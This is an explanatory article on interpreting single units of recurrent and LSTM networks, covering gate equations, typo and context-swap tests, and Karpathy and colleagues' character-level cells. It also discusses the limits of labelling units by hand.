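# Inspecting the Units of Recurrent Networks by Varying Their Inputs, and the Limits of Labelling Them by Hand

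## What a recurrent unit is and how one can question it

A recurrent neural network is a program that processes a sequence, such as a text, one item at a time, and carries a list of numbers forward from each step to the next. Training determines how the list changes, and no programmer assigns a meaning to any number in it. From about 2013, researchers tried to work out what single numbers in such lists represented. They ran text through a trained network, watched how one number changed, then altered the text and watched again. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, reported the best-known examples, which are numbers that follow the length of a line or stay high between quotation marks. In nearly all of this work, a person had to choose which numbers to examine and then interpret them, which limits how much of a network anyone can cover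 this way.

A unit is one number in the list. Units also have other names, and the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) mostly uses "neuron". The value a unit takes at one step is its activation.

### From characters to cells

Much of the early work used networks that predict the next character of a text. The network receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. The text of Tolstoy's *War and Peace* uses 87 different characters, so the list for that text has 87 entries. At every step the network gives a probability to each possible next character, and training adjusts its weights (the multipliers inside it, which stay fixed after training) to raise the probability of the character that comes next. The training objective has no term for brackets or quotations, but a network that predicts "]" well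 has to hold some trace of the earlier "[" somewhere.

The simplest recurrent network has one update rule:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current character, $h_{t-1}$ is the list of unit values from the previous step (the hidden state), $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights, and $b$ is a list of constants. The function tanh squashes each result to between −1 and 1. The rule recomputes the whole hidden state at every character, so old information lasts only if it survives the weights and the squashing at every step.

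Such networks are also hard to train over long gaps. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) showed that each step back multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the squashing function. If the product of these two stays below 1, the signal shrinks exponentially. With a product of 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the signal is left after a hundred steps. The paper addressed this with a unit that feeds back into itself with a weight of exactly 1.0 and no squashing on that path, so its content stays constant until something is added. This unit is the core of the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which could learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

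An LSTM carries two lists, the hidden state $h$ and a memory $c$, the cell state. A unit in the memory is also called a cell. The usual equations are:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \cdot c_{t-1} + i_t \cdot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \cdot \tanh(c_t)$$

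The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the dots multiply lists entry by entry. The candidate $g$ is the new content that could enter the memory. The input gate $i$ sets how much of it does, the forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. Only the hidden state feeds the prediction and the next step's gates. A cell can therefore hold a value for a long time with almost no effect outside the cell, as long as its output gate stays near 0.

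The 1997 design had no forget gate. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) added one in *Learning to Forget* because a memory that only accumulates may grow without limit on a continuous stream with no marked endings.

With the forget gate in place, it is easy to see why a cell can hold a value. If $f = 1$ and $i = 0$, the memory equation reduces to $c_t = c_{t-1}$. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, write out the general case by substituting the equation into itself, starting from an empty memory:

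$$c_t = \sum_{j \le t} \left( i_j \cdot f_{j+1} \cdot f_{j+2} \cdots f_t \right) \cdot g_j$$

So the memory is a weighted sum of all the candidate values computed so far, and the weight of each value is the input gate at its step multiplied by every forget gate since. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, half a percent of a value remains after 50 steps. At 0.99 about 60 percent remains, and at 0.999 about 95 percent.

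In practice, this sum seems to account for most of the LSTM's performance. Levy and colleagues measured perplexity, a score of prediction error where lower is better, on a standard newspaper corpus. The full LSTM reached 83.9. Making the candidate $g$ a plain linear function of the current word lowered perplexity to 80.5, while removing the gates raised it to 140.9.

The entry-by-entry form also gives some reason to look at cells one at a time, since each has its own gates and stored value, and other units affect it only through those gates and the candidate. This does not guarantee that each cell represents only one idea. Researchers have found many units, in artificial networks and in brains, that respond to several unrelated things and are usually called polysemantic.

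### Starting from the unit

Bottom-up inspection starts from a unit and looks for what it responds to. The opposite approach starts from a concept, such as "inside a quotation", and searches the network for units that represent it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split as identifying roles for components versus identifying components for given roles.

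Neuroscientists have argued for years over whether to interpret neurons using concepts taken from behaviour. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) describes two of the positions. Krakauer and colleagues hold that results about neurons make sense only in light of such concepts. Buzsáki answers that most words for behaviour are older than neuroscience, and that there is little guarantee any brain mechanism matches them.

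Both worries also apply to networks. A search that starts from a concept usually needs text already annotated for it, and can find only concepts that someone thought to list. Bottom-up inspection can find others, such as a line-length counter, which few linguists would have looked for. But the person studying the unit still has to recognise the pattern, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that people tend to project familiar concepts onto networks that may be using unfamiliar ones.

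### Observing, changing the text, changing the unit

Whichever end they start the search from, researchers can do three different things with a unit, which they often conflate in the literature.

One way to study a unit is to observe it on unaltered text. This takes little effort and shows which properties of the text accompany high activation, but not which of them cause it. Suppose a unit's activation is high between square brackets in C source code. The text there also tends to be short, full of digits and variable names, and preceded by the name of an array. Observing more C code of the same kind won't show which of these properties the unit responds to. A common shortcut is to look only at top-activating examples, the passages in a collection where the unit's activation is highest, but the conclusion can then depend on which collection is used. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case from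 the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction in the model's activations very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

Changing the text and observing the unit again shows what affects its activation. If two texts differ in one character and the unit's activation differs too, that character caused the difference. The best comparison is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under test. In practice, a change can introduce other differences that the researcher didn't intend. For example, putting "x" where C requires "[" also produces code that doesn't compile. Such code rarely or never appeared in training, so the unit may be responding partly to its oddity. Trying several replacements helps with this problem. Changing the text cannot establish whether the rest of the network uses the unit.

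To learn whether a model uses what a unit encodes, one has to change the unit and observe the output. The simplest way is ablation, which sets the unit to zero. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses a more precise method. It gives a model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaces one neuron's value with the value it took when the prompt contained a different year. If that neuron carries the year, the prediction should shift to match. The paper describes observation as showing what a unit encodes, and intervention as showing what the model uses.

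Changing a unit's value can show that the output depends on the unit, but not what the unit responds to. A null result is weak evidence that the unit doesn't matter, because a second unit may carry the same information. Sajjad and colleagues point out that finding groups of units that work together would require ablating every combination, which is computationally infeasible. Setting a unit to zero isn't always a neutral change either. If a cell sits at −1 outside brackets and +1 inside them, the rest of the network may never have received a zero from it.

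Recent work on language models suggests that what activates a unit often differs from what the unit does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on text about business competition and, when amplified, pushes the model towards words about war. The two are related (trade war, bidding war), but neither would lead anyone to the other. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), among features that could be described reliably on both sides, what activated the feature and what it promoted differed in meaning in 70.7 percent of cases. These features are directions that a second network extracts from a language model's activations, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to LSTM cells. Still, it is a reason to distrust any claim about what a unit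 does that rests on observation alone.

### Measuring the response of one unit

Changing the text lends itself to a simple measure. Take a text, replace the character at position $t$, and run the network on both versions. The response of unit $j$, $k$ steps after the change, is

$$\Delta_j(k) = h_j^{\text{changed}}(t+k) - h_j^{\text{original}}(t+k)$$

After position $t$ the two texts are identical, so any remaining difference comes from the replaced character. The same subtraction works on the memory $c$.

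Researchers have used several related formulas. *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hermans and Schrauwen, 2013) measured the distance between a whole layer's states with and without a typo in the input. That distance is the square root of the sum of $\Delta_j(k)^2$ over the units in the layer, so it shows how long the typo affects the layer but not which units it affects.

In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) used artificial signals instead of natural input. They isolated single cells from trained LSTMs, fed them a sudden step and a sine wave, and recorded how far each cell's output moved and how long it took to settle. In a 64-cell network trained to classify handwritten digits pixel by pixel, settling times separated fast cells from slow ones. These measurements don't depend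 on human judgement, but they describe each cell in isolation and don't show what in a digit activates it.

A cell that tracks square brackets is a toy example of what the response can reveal. Karpathy and colleagues say that writing down weights for a cell that tracks quotations is a simple exercise, and the bracket cell is no harder. On "[", it needs $f = 0$, $i = 1$ and $g = 1$, which clears the memory and stores a 1. On "]", it needs $f = 0$ and $i = 0$, which clears the memory and stores nothing. On every other character, it needs $f = 1$ and $i = 0$, which leaves the memory unchanged.

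Real gates never quite reach 0 or 1, but they come close enough. If a forget gate has a constant term of +10 and a weight of −20 on each of the two brackets, it equals σ(10), or about 0.99995, on ordinary characters. A stored 1 is therefore still about 0.96 after a thousand of them.

Now run the ideal cell on "a[bc]d", and again with "x" in place of "[".

| Original text | f | i | Memory | Changed text | Memory | Difference |
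|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | a | 0 | 0 |
| [ | 0 | 1 | 1 | x | 0 | −1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | b | 0 | −1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | c | 0 | −1 |
| ] | 0 | 0 | 0 | ] | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0 | d | 0 | 0 |

The difference is −1 from the replaced bracket through the last character before "]", which is the span the cell was tracking, and 0 everywhere else. With the output gate fully open, the difference in the hidden state is −tanh(1), about −0.76, over the same span and 0 elsewhere.

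Suppose a second cell counts bracket depth, adding 1 on "[" and subtracting 1 on "]". On "a[bc]d" it also reads 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, so observing the two cells on this text doesn't distinguish them, but replacing the opening bracket does. Without that bracket, the counter drops to −1 at "]" and stays there, so its difference from the original reading never returns to 0.

A third cell might switch on for round brackets as well as square ones. Both tests would give the same results for it as for the first cell, so someone would have to think of trying "(" to tell the two apart.

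Someone also has to put the pattern into words, because no formula does this. "Inside square brackets" is the obvious label for the toy cell, but the cell is 1 on the opening bracket and 0 on the closing one, and the label doesn't specify whether either bracket counts as "inside". Those are the characters that would test the label most precisely. "Array index" would fit most of the same spans in C code but predict something different on ordinary prose. Huang and colleagues found similar ambiguity even in a label as plain as "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003, and they remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations".

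Measuring responses at scale doesn't remove the problem. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) measured how each unit's response in a word-level LSTM changed when they swapped the preceding passage, rather than a single character. They got usable response curves for 635 of the 650 units in the upper layer. About 13 percent of those units kept more than half of the initial difference for over seven words. The researchers could identify these units automatically from the curves, but they reported that almost all of them were "of unknown function".

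## Typos and swapped contexts: measuring a network's memory up to 2013

People had interpreted single recurrent units well before 2013, but mostly in networks with very few units. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a network with two hidden units to predict a stream of bits in which every third bit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched. After training, one unit was highly active when the recent bits were identical, and the other when they alternated.

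In another experiment in the same paper, with 150 hidden units and a vocabulary of 29 words, Elman analysed the whole hidden state rather than individual units. Each unit takes part in representing many words, and he warned that the activation of a single one "may be uninterpretable in isolation". He averaged the hidden state over all occurrences of each word and grouped the averages by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs, with further groups for animals, food and breakable things, although the network received every word as an arbitrary code. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already clustered the hidden states of a network trained on a small artificial grammar, and found that these states carried information about the whole path taken through the grammar.

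Elman also froze the weights and replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", throughout a new set of 10,000 sentences. The average state for "zog" fell where the average for "man" had been, although "zog" was not in the training data. Tony Plate pointed out that such averages could be misleading. The hidden state depends on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow similar words, so their averages could resemble each other even in a network that has learned nothing. Elman therefore clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual states from the original experiment and found the same groups. That check doesn't cover "zog", which followed exactly the words that "man" would have followed.

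Single cells were easier to interpret in LSTMs trained on artificial strings. In 2001, Gers and Schmidhuber, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, reported that LSTMs could learn strings of a's, then b's, then c's, with the same number of each. As far as they knew, no recurrent network had done this before. A year later, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, described how a network with two memory cells usually does it. One cell counts up on each "a" and down on each "b", with slightly smaller steps up than down, so its value shows when the two numbers match. On a "c", the gates empty the cell. The other cell does the same for b's and c's, and when those match, the network predicts the end of the string. Networks trained on strings with at most 10 of each letter could handle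 28 of each on average.

*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) found the same counting cells in LSTMs trained on such strings, but found the states of GRUs, a related type of gated network, much harder to interpret. So even on a task with a known solution, whether single units can be interpreted depends on the architecture.

In all of this work, the researchers designed the sequences, so they knew roughly what a network would have to keep track of. Nobody knows this as well for ordinary text.

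### Three networks trained on Wikipedia

Hermans and Schrauwen trained recurrent networks on ordinary text and measured how long a change in the input continues to affect them, which doesn't require such a list. They wanted to know whether stacking recurrent layers produces several time scales, with the lower layers following the last few characters and the higher layers following longer stretches. Each layer updates like a simple recurrent network, without gates, but the layers above the bottom one take the hidden state of the layer below as input instead of the current character.

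They compared one plain network with two five-layer networks, all trained to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. In the first deep network, called "top-output" here, only the highest layer feeds the prediction. In the second, the "all-output" network, every layer contributes to the prediction directly.

| Network | Units | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2,119 | 1.610 |
| Top-output | 5 layers of 727 | 1.541 |
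| All-output | 5 layers of 706 | 1.557 |

Bits per character is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the character that came next. Lower is better, and 1.6 bits corresponds to a probability of about 0.33.

Each network has about 4.9 million trainable parameters. One reviewer suspected that the plain network had fewer, but the counts in Hermans and Schrauwen's reply differ by less than 0.1 percent. The reply is published with the paper's reviews under its submission title, *Training and Analysing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*. A bigger limitation is that they trained only one network of each kind, because each took around ten days. They said that in their experience networks this large vary little between training runs.

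### The typo test

For the typo test, they ran a network on two copies of the same passage. After 100 characters, they replaced one character in one copy with a random one, and from then on recorded the Euclidean distance between the two copies' hidden states in each layer. They divided this distance by its value at the typo, so that each curve starts at 1, and averaged the results over 50,000 instances.

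The effect of the typo faded at very different speeds in different layers. In the all-output network, the difference faded quickly in the bottom three layers and lasted only in the top two. In the top-output network, the bottom two layers had fairly short memories, and the top three had very long memories of almost the same length. Hermans and Schrauwen attributed this to how they trained the network. They had added one layer at a time, so each middle layer had once been the top layer and had probably acquired its long memory then. In the plain network, the difference shrank faster at first, but some of it remained for a long time.

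Some of this ordering could come from the architecture alone, since the bottom layer holds a fading record of the text, the second layer holds a fading record of that record, and so on upwards. They therefore ran the typo test on an untrained deep network too, and the differences between layers were far smaller. They reported this in one sentence without giving the curves, but it is an important control that rules out the simplest version of the worry Plate had raised about averages.

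The same pattern has since appeared in transformers, a very different type of network. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, swapped single words in the input of the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA and measured each unit's response at every later position. They chose each replacement from the five words that another model rated most probable in that position, a less crude change than substituting a random character. The swaps affected later layers for longer, and an untrained model showed no such pattern.

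### Swapping the context

A difference can persist in the hidden state without affecting the predictions. For the context test, Hermans and Schrauwen replaced the first 100 characters of a passage with text from elsewhere in the test set, then switched back to the original passage. They measured how much worse the predictions were than with the right context, again averaging over 50,000 instances.

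Both deep networks took longer than the plain one to recover from the 100 wrong characters. The paper interprets this as a sign that the deep networks use a longer context. Slow recovery could also mean that a network is bad at discarding a wrong context, but the deep networks predict better overall, which favours the first interpretation. The plain network's quick recovery suggests that the long-lasting trace of a typo in its hidden state has little effect on its predictions, although a single typo and 100 wrong characters are too different to compare directly.

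They also tested single layers of the all-output network by computing the prediction from one layer's state after the wrong context and the other four layers' states after the right one. The time scales largely agreed with those from the typo test. This method intervenes on the network itself, and Huang and colleagues later used the same type of intervention on single neurons.

Hermans and Schrauwen also tried a cruder intervention, removing one layer's contribution to the output. Prediction suffered most without the top layer's contribution, and second most without the bottom layer's. When they generated text without the bottom layer's contribution, the network soon produced long runs of rare characters. Without the top layer's, it produced strings of roughly word length built from common syllables. They were cautious about these results because the layers' contributions probably depend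 on each other. For example, one layer might cancel a strong bias in another.

### A parenthesis of 296 characters

Their analysis of brackets came closest to identifying what the network held in memory. In the all-output network, each layer contributes a score for every possible next character, including ")". They plotted these scores over a passage with 296 characters between its parentheses. The top layer's score for ")" rose strongly after the opening bracket, stayed high for the whole phrase, and dropped as soon as the bracket closed. The total probability of ")" had brief peaks inside the phrase and was extremely low elsewhere.

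The training sequences were 250 characters long, so the network had never processed a parenthesis this long in one piece. Hermans and Schrauwen concluded that it had learned something like a stable state that it enters at "(" and leaves at ")", rather than memorising phrases of particular lengths.

The exceptions show that this state is less general than "inside parentheses":

- If several sentences stood between the brackets, the score dropped at the first full stop. Full stops in abbreviations such as "e.g." didn't have this effect.
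- If a sentence began with an opening bracket, the score didn't rise at all.
- The network couldn't cope with nested brackets, perhaps because they are rare in the training text.

A more accurate description would be something like "inside a parenthesis that began partway through the current sentence". Someone who had seen only the 296-character example would have had no reason to add the condition about where the parenthesis began.

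They then tested whether the networks close brackets in text they generate themselves. Each trial started from 100 characters of real text ending in "(", and counted as a failure if the network produced a second "(" or went 500 characters without a ")". Over 2,000 trials, the all-output network failed 12 percent of the time, the top-output network 16 percent and the plain network 28 percent. With that many trials, the gaps are probably not sampling noise. The all-output network did best here although the top-output network is slightly better at predicting characters overall, so better prediction doesn't necessarily mean better bracket closing.

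The score for ")" was interpretable because each output of the network corresponds to a known character. The 706 hidden units of the top layer have no such labels. The plot doesn't show whether one of these units stores the open bracket or hundreds store it together.

### What averaging bought and what it cost

The main advantage of these tests is that they require no interpretation. The typo test gives every layer of any recurrent network a number that can be compared with those of other layers, and running it 50,000 times takes only computing time. Averaging over many passages also removes most of the influence of any particular text or typo.

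But averaging over passages hides effects that occur in only some of them. Suppose that 50 characters after a typo, the average distance is 0.01 of its starting value. Every typo might leave a 1 percent trace, or 99 in a hundred might leave nothing while the hundredth, which falls on an opening bracket, leaves a full-sized difference. The average is the same in both cases, but someone looking for a bracket cell would care about the second. A curve plotted only against the number of characters also hides the effect of full stops on brackets.

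Later studies recovered some of this detail by averaging less. Skrill and Norman-Haignere recorded each swapped word's position relative to sentence boundaries and found that in later layers its influence fell off at the boundary, even with all punctuation removed. Chien and colleagues applied the context swap to an LSTM, and for their main measurements they joined the swapped passage to the shared text with a comma and "and". When the passage ended with a full stop instead, most units showed little trace of it. A unit's time scale of, say, seven words therefore holds only within a sentence.

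Pooling the units of a layer also loses information. The distance is 1 whether one unit changes by 1 or a hundred units each change by 0.1. Chien and colleagues avoided this by measuring every unit separately, and found that around 70 percent of them lost the old context within three words. We can still tell little about what a unit tracks from how long it holds the context. Two units in their network, which earlier work had identified as tracking singular and plural subjects, both had a time scale of about three words.

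Researchers can get a label from the test itself by choosing a change with an obvious name. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) compared each neuron's average activation on inputs with and without typos, and called the 0.5 percent with the largest increase "typo neurons". They then set these neurons to zero in the smallest Gemma 2 model and tested it on naming a word from its definition. Accuracy fell from 86 to 73 percent on inputs with typos, but it fell even more on clean inputs, from 100 to 84 percent. Removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons therefore matter for the task even when there are no typos, so "typo neuron" describes how the researchers found them better than what they do.

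Hermans and Schrauwen considered examining single units. A reviewer had asked whether the higher layers really process more abstract properties of the text, and in their reply, published with *Training and Analysing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, they agreed that their evidence was "only suggestive". They wrote that one possible test was to search for the text that activates each unit most and compare the results across layers. They left it out for lack of space and time, and because the search is difficult when the input consists of discrete characters, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. Someone would also have had to read the texts found for each unit and judge how abstract they were.

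## The character-level LSTM study of 2015 and 2016

Hermans and Schrauwen examined whole layers rather than single cells. Two years later, Karpathy and colleagues at Stanford searched networks trained on ordinary text for single cells whose behaviour a person could describe. They released the study in June 2015 and presented it at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2016.

An LSTM can clearly contain a cell that tracks quotation marks. It was less clear that training would find the weights for one, because training changes the weights in small steps using an approximate error signal and might settle on something messier. Karpathy and colleagues knew of no earlier demonstration on real-world data, so they had the fairly narrow aim of showing that such cells exist. One convincing cell is enough to show that, no matter how many others someone had to look through to find it,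 but that number matters a great deal for any claim about how much of a network people can understand this way.

### Two texts and 66 networks

They chose two texts with very different amounts of structure. *War and Peace* has 3,258,246 characters of almost entirely plain English. The Linux kernel's source code, with its files shuffled and joined into one, has 6,206,996 characters and uses 101 different ones. They kept about 300,000 characters of each text for testing.

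On each text they trained LSTMs and GRUs at four sizes and plain recurrent networks at the three smaller sizes, all with one, two or three layers, for a total of 33 networks per text. They matched the networks by number of parameters, at roughly 50,000, 130,000, 400,000 and 1.3 million. A one-layer LSTM of the largest size had 512 cells, and deeper networks had narrower layers to keep the same total. During training, the error signal reached back at most 100 characters.

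LSTMs and GRUs predicted about equally well, and both clearly beat the plain networks. A second layer usually helped, while a third had mixed results.

### Colouring a text by one cell

To inspect a cell, they ran their best LSTM over a passage and coloured each character by tanh(c), the squashed value of the cell's memory at that point, from red at −1 to blue at +1. A cell that tracks quotations appears as a solid block of colour between quotation marks, but someone has to spot this pattern by eye. CS231n's *RNNs & LSTMs*, notes on a Stanford lecture from early 2016, describes the method as going through the cells manually.

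The table lists the cells the paper describes. The last column gives another property that usually occurs with the reported one in ordinary text, and that the cell might respond to instead.

| Cell | Reported behaviour | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Line length | Starts high after a newline and falls slowly with each character | Number of words since the newline |
| Quotation | On inside quotation marks | Wording typical of speech |
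| If-statement | On inside the parentheses after "if" | Comparisons and other logical conditions |
| Strings and comments | On inside both | English words in the middle of code |
| Indentation | Rises as a block of code is indented further | Number of braces still open |

Karpathy and colleagues did not alter the text to distinguish between these possibilities. They found the cells by observation and named them by hand. Some of the possibilities are less likely than others. A cell that stays on through a long quotation, whatever the quotation is about, probably isn't responding to wording. The paper does not report how often any cell's value matched its description, although a short program could have compared the quotation cell with the quotation marks in the whole test set.

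The indentation cell seems to have several labels. The paper links it to the indentation of a block of code, while the lecture notes mention cells that respond to how deeply an expression is nested. The Stanford slides that Dhruv Batra reused in a Georgia Tech course label it "code depth cell". These descriptions mostly agree in tidy code. They differ when a long function call continues on an indented second line without opening a new block, or when an unindented line contains several layers of parentheses.

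The quotation cell shows what altering the text could have added. In the version of *War and Peace* they used, the same straight mark opens and closes quotations, whereas the toy bracket cell described earlier could switch on at "[" and off at "]". A cell could track quotations in two ways. It could flip at every mark, because the gates receive the previous hidden state and can therefore depend on whether the cell is already on. Or it could use the neighbouring characters, switching on at a mark that follows a space and off at a mark that follows punctuation.

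Take the text *He said, "Go." Then he left. "Stop!"* and delete the first quotation mark:

| Words | Original text, either cell | Changed text, flipping cell | Changed text, neighbour cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go. | on | off | off |
| Then he left. | off | on | off |
| Stop! | on | off | on |

The two cells produce the same colours on a correctly punctuated text. After the deletion, the flipping cell gets every later quotation wrong until something resets it, while the neighbour cell recovers at the next opening mark. The evidence in the paper supports the label "inside quotation marks" for both cells, but they would fail on different texts.

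### A quotation longer than the training window

In one example, the quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, even though errors were propagated back through only 100 characters during training. Hermans and Schrauwen had found something similar with their 296-character parenthesis. Karpathy and colleagues hypothesised that such cells first develop on shorter patterns and then also work on longer ones.

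The arithmetic makes this plausible. If nothing refreshes the stored value, a forget gate that averages 0.997 keeps 74 percent of it over 100 characters and 50 percent over 230. Training on short quotations favors a forget gate very close to 1, and such a gate also works on long quotations because nothing in the cell limits storage to 100 characters.

An untrained network could hardly produce this pattern. All weights started between −0.08 and 0.08, which puts every gate near 0.5. A stored value therefore roughly halves at each character and falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten. The ability to hold a value for longer must come from training, even if the exact rule for switching on and off remains uncertain.

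### The 5 percent estimate

In a May 2015 blog post, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) estimates that about 5 percent of cells learned "quite interesting and interpretible algorithms", and says that a large portion do nothing interpretable. The paper doesn't estimate how common interpretable cells are.

The post doesn't specify which network the figure refers to, how many cells were examined, or what a cell had to do to qualify. The best *War and Peace* LSTM had three layers, and its parameter count implies a little over 700 cells. If the figure refers to that network, 5 percent would be around 35 cells, many more than the paper describes.

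The lecture notes repeat the 5 percent figure as the share of cells in which "you spot something interesting". That is probably the best way to interpret it, and it means the figure depends on the viewer and the display as well as the network. Cells that hold steady over a long span are easier to spot in coloured text. A cell that switches on only after "th", or at the third letter of every word, would look random to someone skimming the page, even though it followed an exact rule. The figure could therefore be too low, but it could also be too high, because nobody checked the labels against new or altered text.

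Karpathy also shows four units from an LSTM trained on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia, coloured by the hidden state instead of the memory. He first describes such a unit as "randomly chosen", but then introduces these four as ones he had found and thought interesting, and adds that many others aren't.

One unit's activation is high inside web addresses. Another's is high inside the double square brackets that mark links on Wikipedia, but only after the second "[". A third changes roughly linearly from the start of a link to its end, and a fourth drops sharply after the first "w" of "www". Karpathy tentatively suggests a use for each. He writes that the third might make certain characters more or less likely depending on the position within the link, and ends the suggestion with "(perhaps?)".

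Karpathy warns in the post that many of these conclusions are "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state is very large and its information is mostly spread over many units. For example, the link unit switches on at the second "[", so something has to register the first. Karpathy supposes that a different unit does this, but doesn't identify it. The label therefore describes one part of a mechanism whose other parts are unknown.

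### How long the gates stay open

Other measurements in the study required no labels. Karpathy and colleagues computed the fraction of the time that each gate's value was below 0.1, which they called left-saturated, or above 0.9, which they called right-saturated. They then plotted each gate as a point with these two fractions as coordinates.

Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time. The paper calls their cells "nearly perfect integrators", since they keep their stored values and add to them. No forget gate was below 0.1 all the time, so no cell discarded its past at every step. No output gate was permanently open or shut.

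Gates in the first layer, by contrast, mostly had intermediate values in every model, and Karpathy and colleagues couldn't explain why. The first layer of a GRU showed a related effect. A GRU's update gate sets how much of a unit's old value to replace, and its reset gate sets how much of the previous hidden state goes into the replacement. In the first layer, the update gate was rarely near 0 and the reset gate almost never near 1, so the layer made little use of earlier characters. This fits with Hermans and Schrauwen's result that the effect of a typo fades fastest in the lowest layers.

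The cut-off of 0.9 is rather loose for drawing conclusions about long memory. A cell with its forget gate at 0.91 loses its contents within a sentence, while one at 0.999 can hold them for a paragraph, yet both can appear at the same point on the plot.

The plot also doesn't connect the gates to the named cells, and this would have been useful for the line-length cell in particular. There are at least two ways for a cell to fall slowly from 1 after a newline. With $k$ the number of characters since then, they are:

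$$c_k = f^k \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_k = 1 - k\delta$$

In the first, the forget gate is slightly below 1 and the value shrinks by a constant proportion with each character. With $f = 0.98$, the value is 0.24 after 70 characters, the typical line length in this text. In the second, the forget gate is 1 and each character subtracts a small amount $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.011$, the value after 70 characters is 0.23.

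On lines of normal length, both cells would appear as a gradual change of colour. On a line of 300 characters, the first cell would level off just above 0 and the second would fall to about −2.3. One could also tell which cell the network has by reading the forget gate's values or by running the network on a passage with the newlines removed.

### What a window of 20 characters misses

Karpathy and colleagues tested whether the networks use information from far back in the text by comparing them with n-gram models, which can't. An n-gram model records how often each character followed each short string in the training text, and uses shorter strings when a long one is rare. The largest n-gram model they tested, the 20-gram model, predicts from the previous 20 characters.

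The table gives the loss, which is the same measure as bits per character but uses natural logarithms, so a loss of 1.077 equals 1.55 bits per character.

| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 20-gram | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Best plain recurrent network | 1.239 | 1.116 |
| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

The paper compares 1.077 with 1.195 for the novel and 0.84 with 0.889 for the code. The 1.077 comes from a GRU and the 0.84 from an LSTM. The 20-gram model's file is 3 gigabytes, while the largest networks take up 11 megabytes.

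Karpathy and colleagues call this only weak evidence of memory beyond 20 characters, which seems right. The n-gram models use a smoothing method that was designed for words and may not suit characters. On *War and Peace*, they also stop improving at seven characters of context, presumably because most longer strings are too rare for their counts to help. A network could therefore outperform them by making better use of the same 20 characters. The researchers trained an ordinary neural network on a fixed window, which could have tested this, but it overfitted and they report results only up to six characters. Network size also matters, since no LSTM with 400,000 parameters or fewer beat the 20-gram model on Linux code.

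A breakdown by character is more convincing. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM's largest advantage is on the carriage return, the character that ends a line. It occurs about every 70 characters, so the 20-gram model's window usually doesn't include the previous one, and the model can't measure the length of the current line. On Linux code, the ten characters with the largest advantage include the closing brace, the closing parenthesis, the closing square bracket and the tab.

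Some characters on these lists are harder to explain. The LSTM's top ten for *War and Peace* also include the digits 7 and 8, while the 20-gram model does better on 0, 2, 5 and 9. Digits are rare in a novel, so these differences may well be noise.

*The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, Goldberg's reply to the blog post, reached a similar view. Goldberg generated text from simple character counts and found that a context of ten characters was enough to produce passable imitation Shakespeare, about as good as the network's. But on Linux code, even 20 characters weren't nearly enough to keep the indentation and brackets in order. A counting model could do better if someone thought to add a record of whether a parenthesis was still open, whereas the LSTM had apparently learned to track this from the text.

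Goldberg was impressed, provided the blog post's samples weren't cherry-picked. The paper's test of closing braces largely meets that condition because it covers the braces in the test set, not selected samples. Karpathy and colleagues grouped the closing braces by distance from the matching opening brace and compared the average probability each model gave them. The LSTM was only slightly better at distances up to 20 characters, but its advantage then grew until the distance reached about 60.

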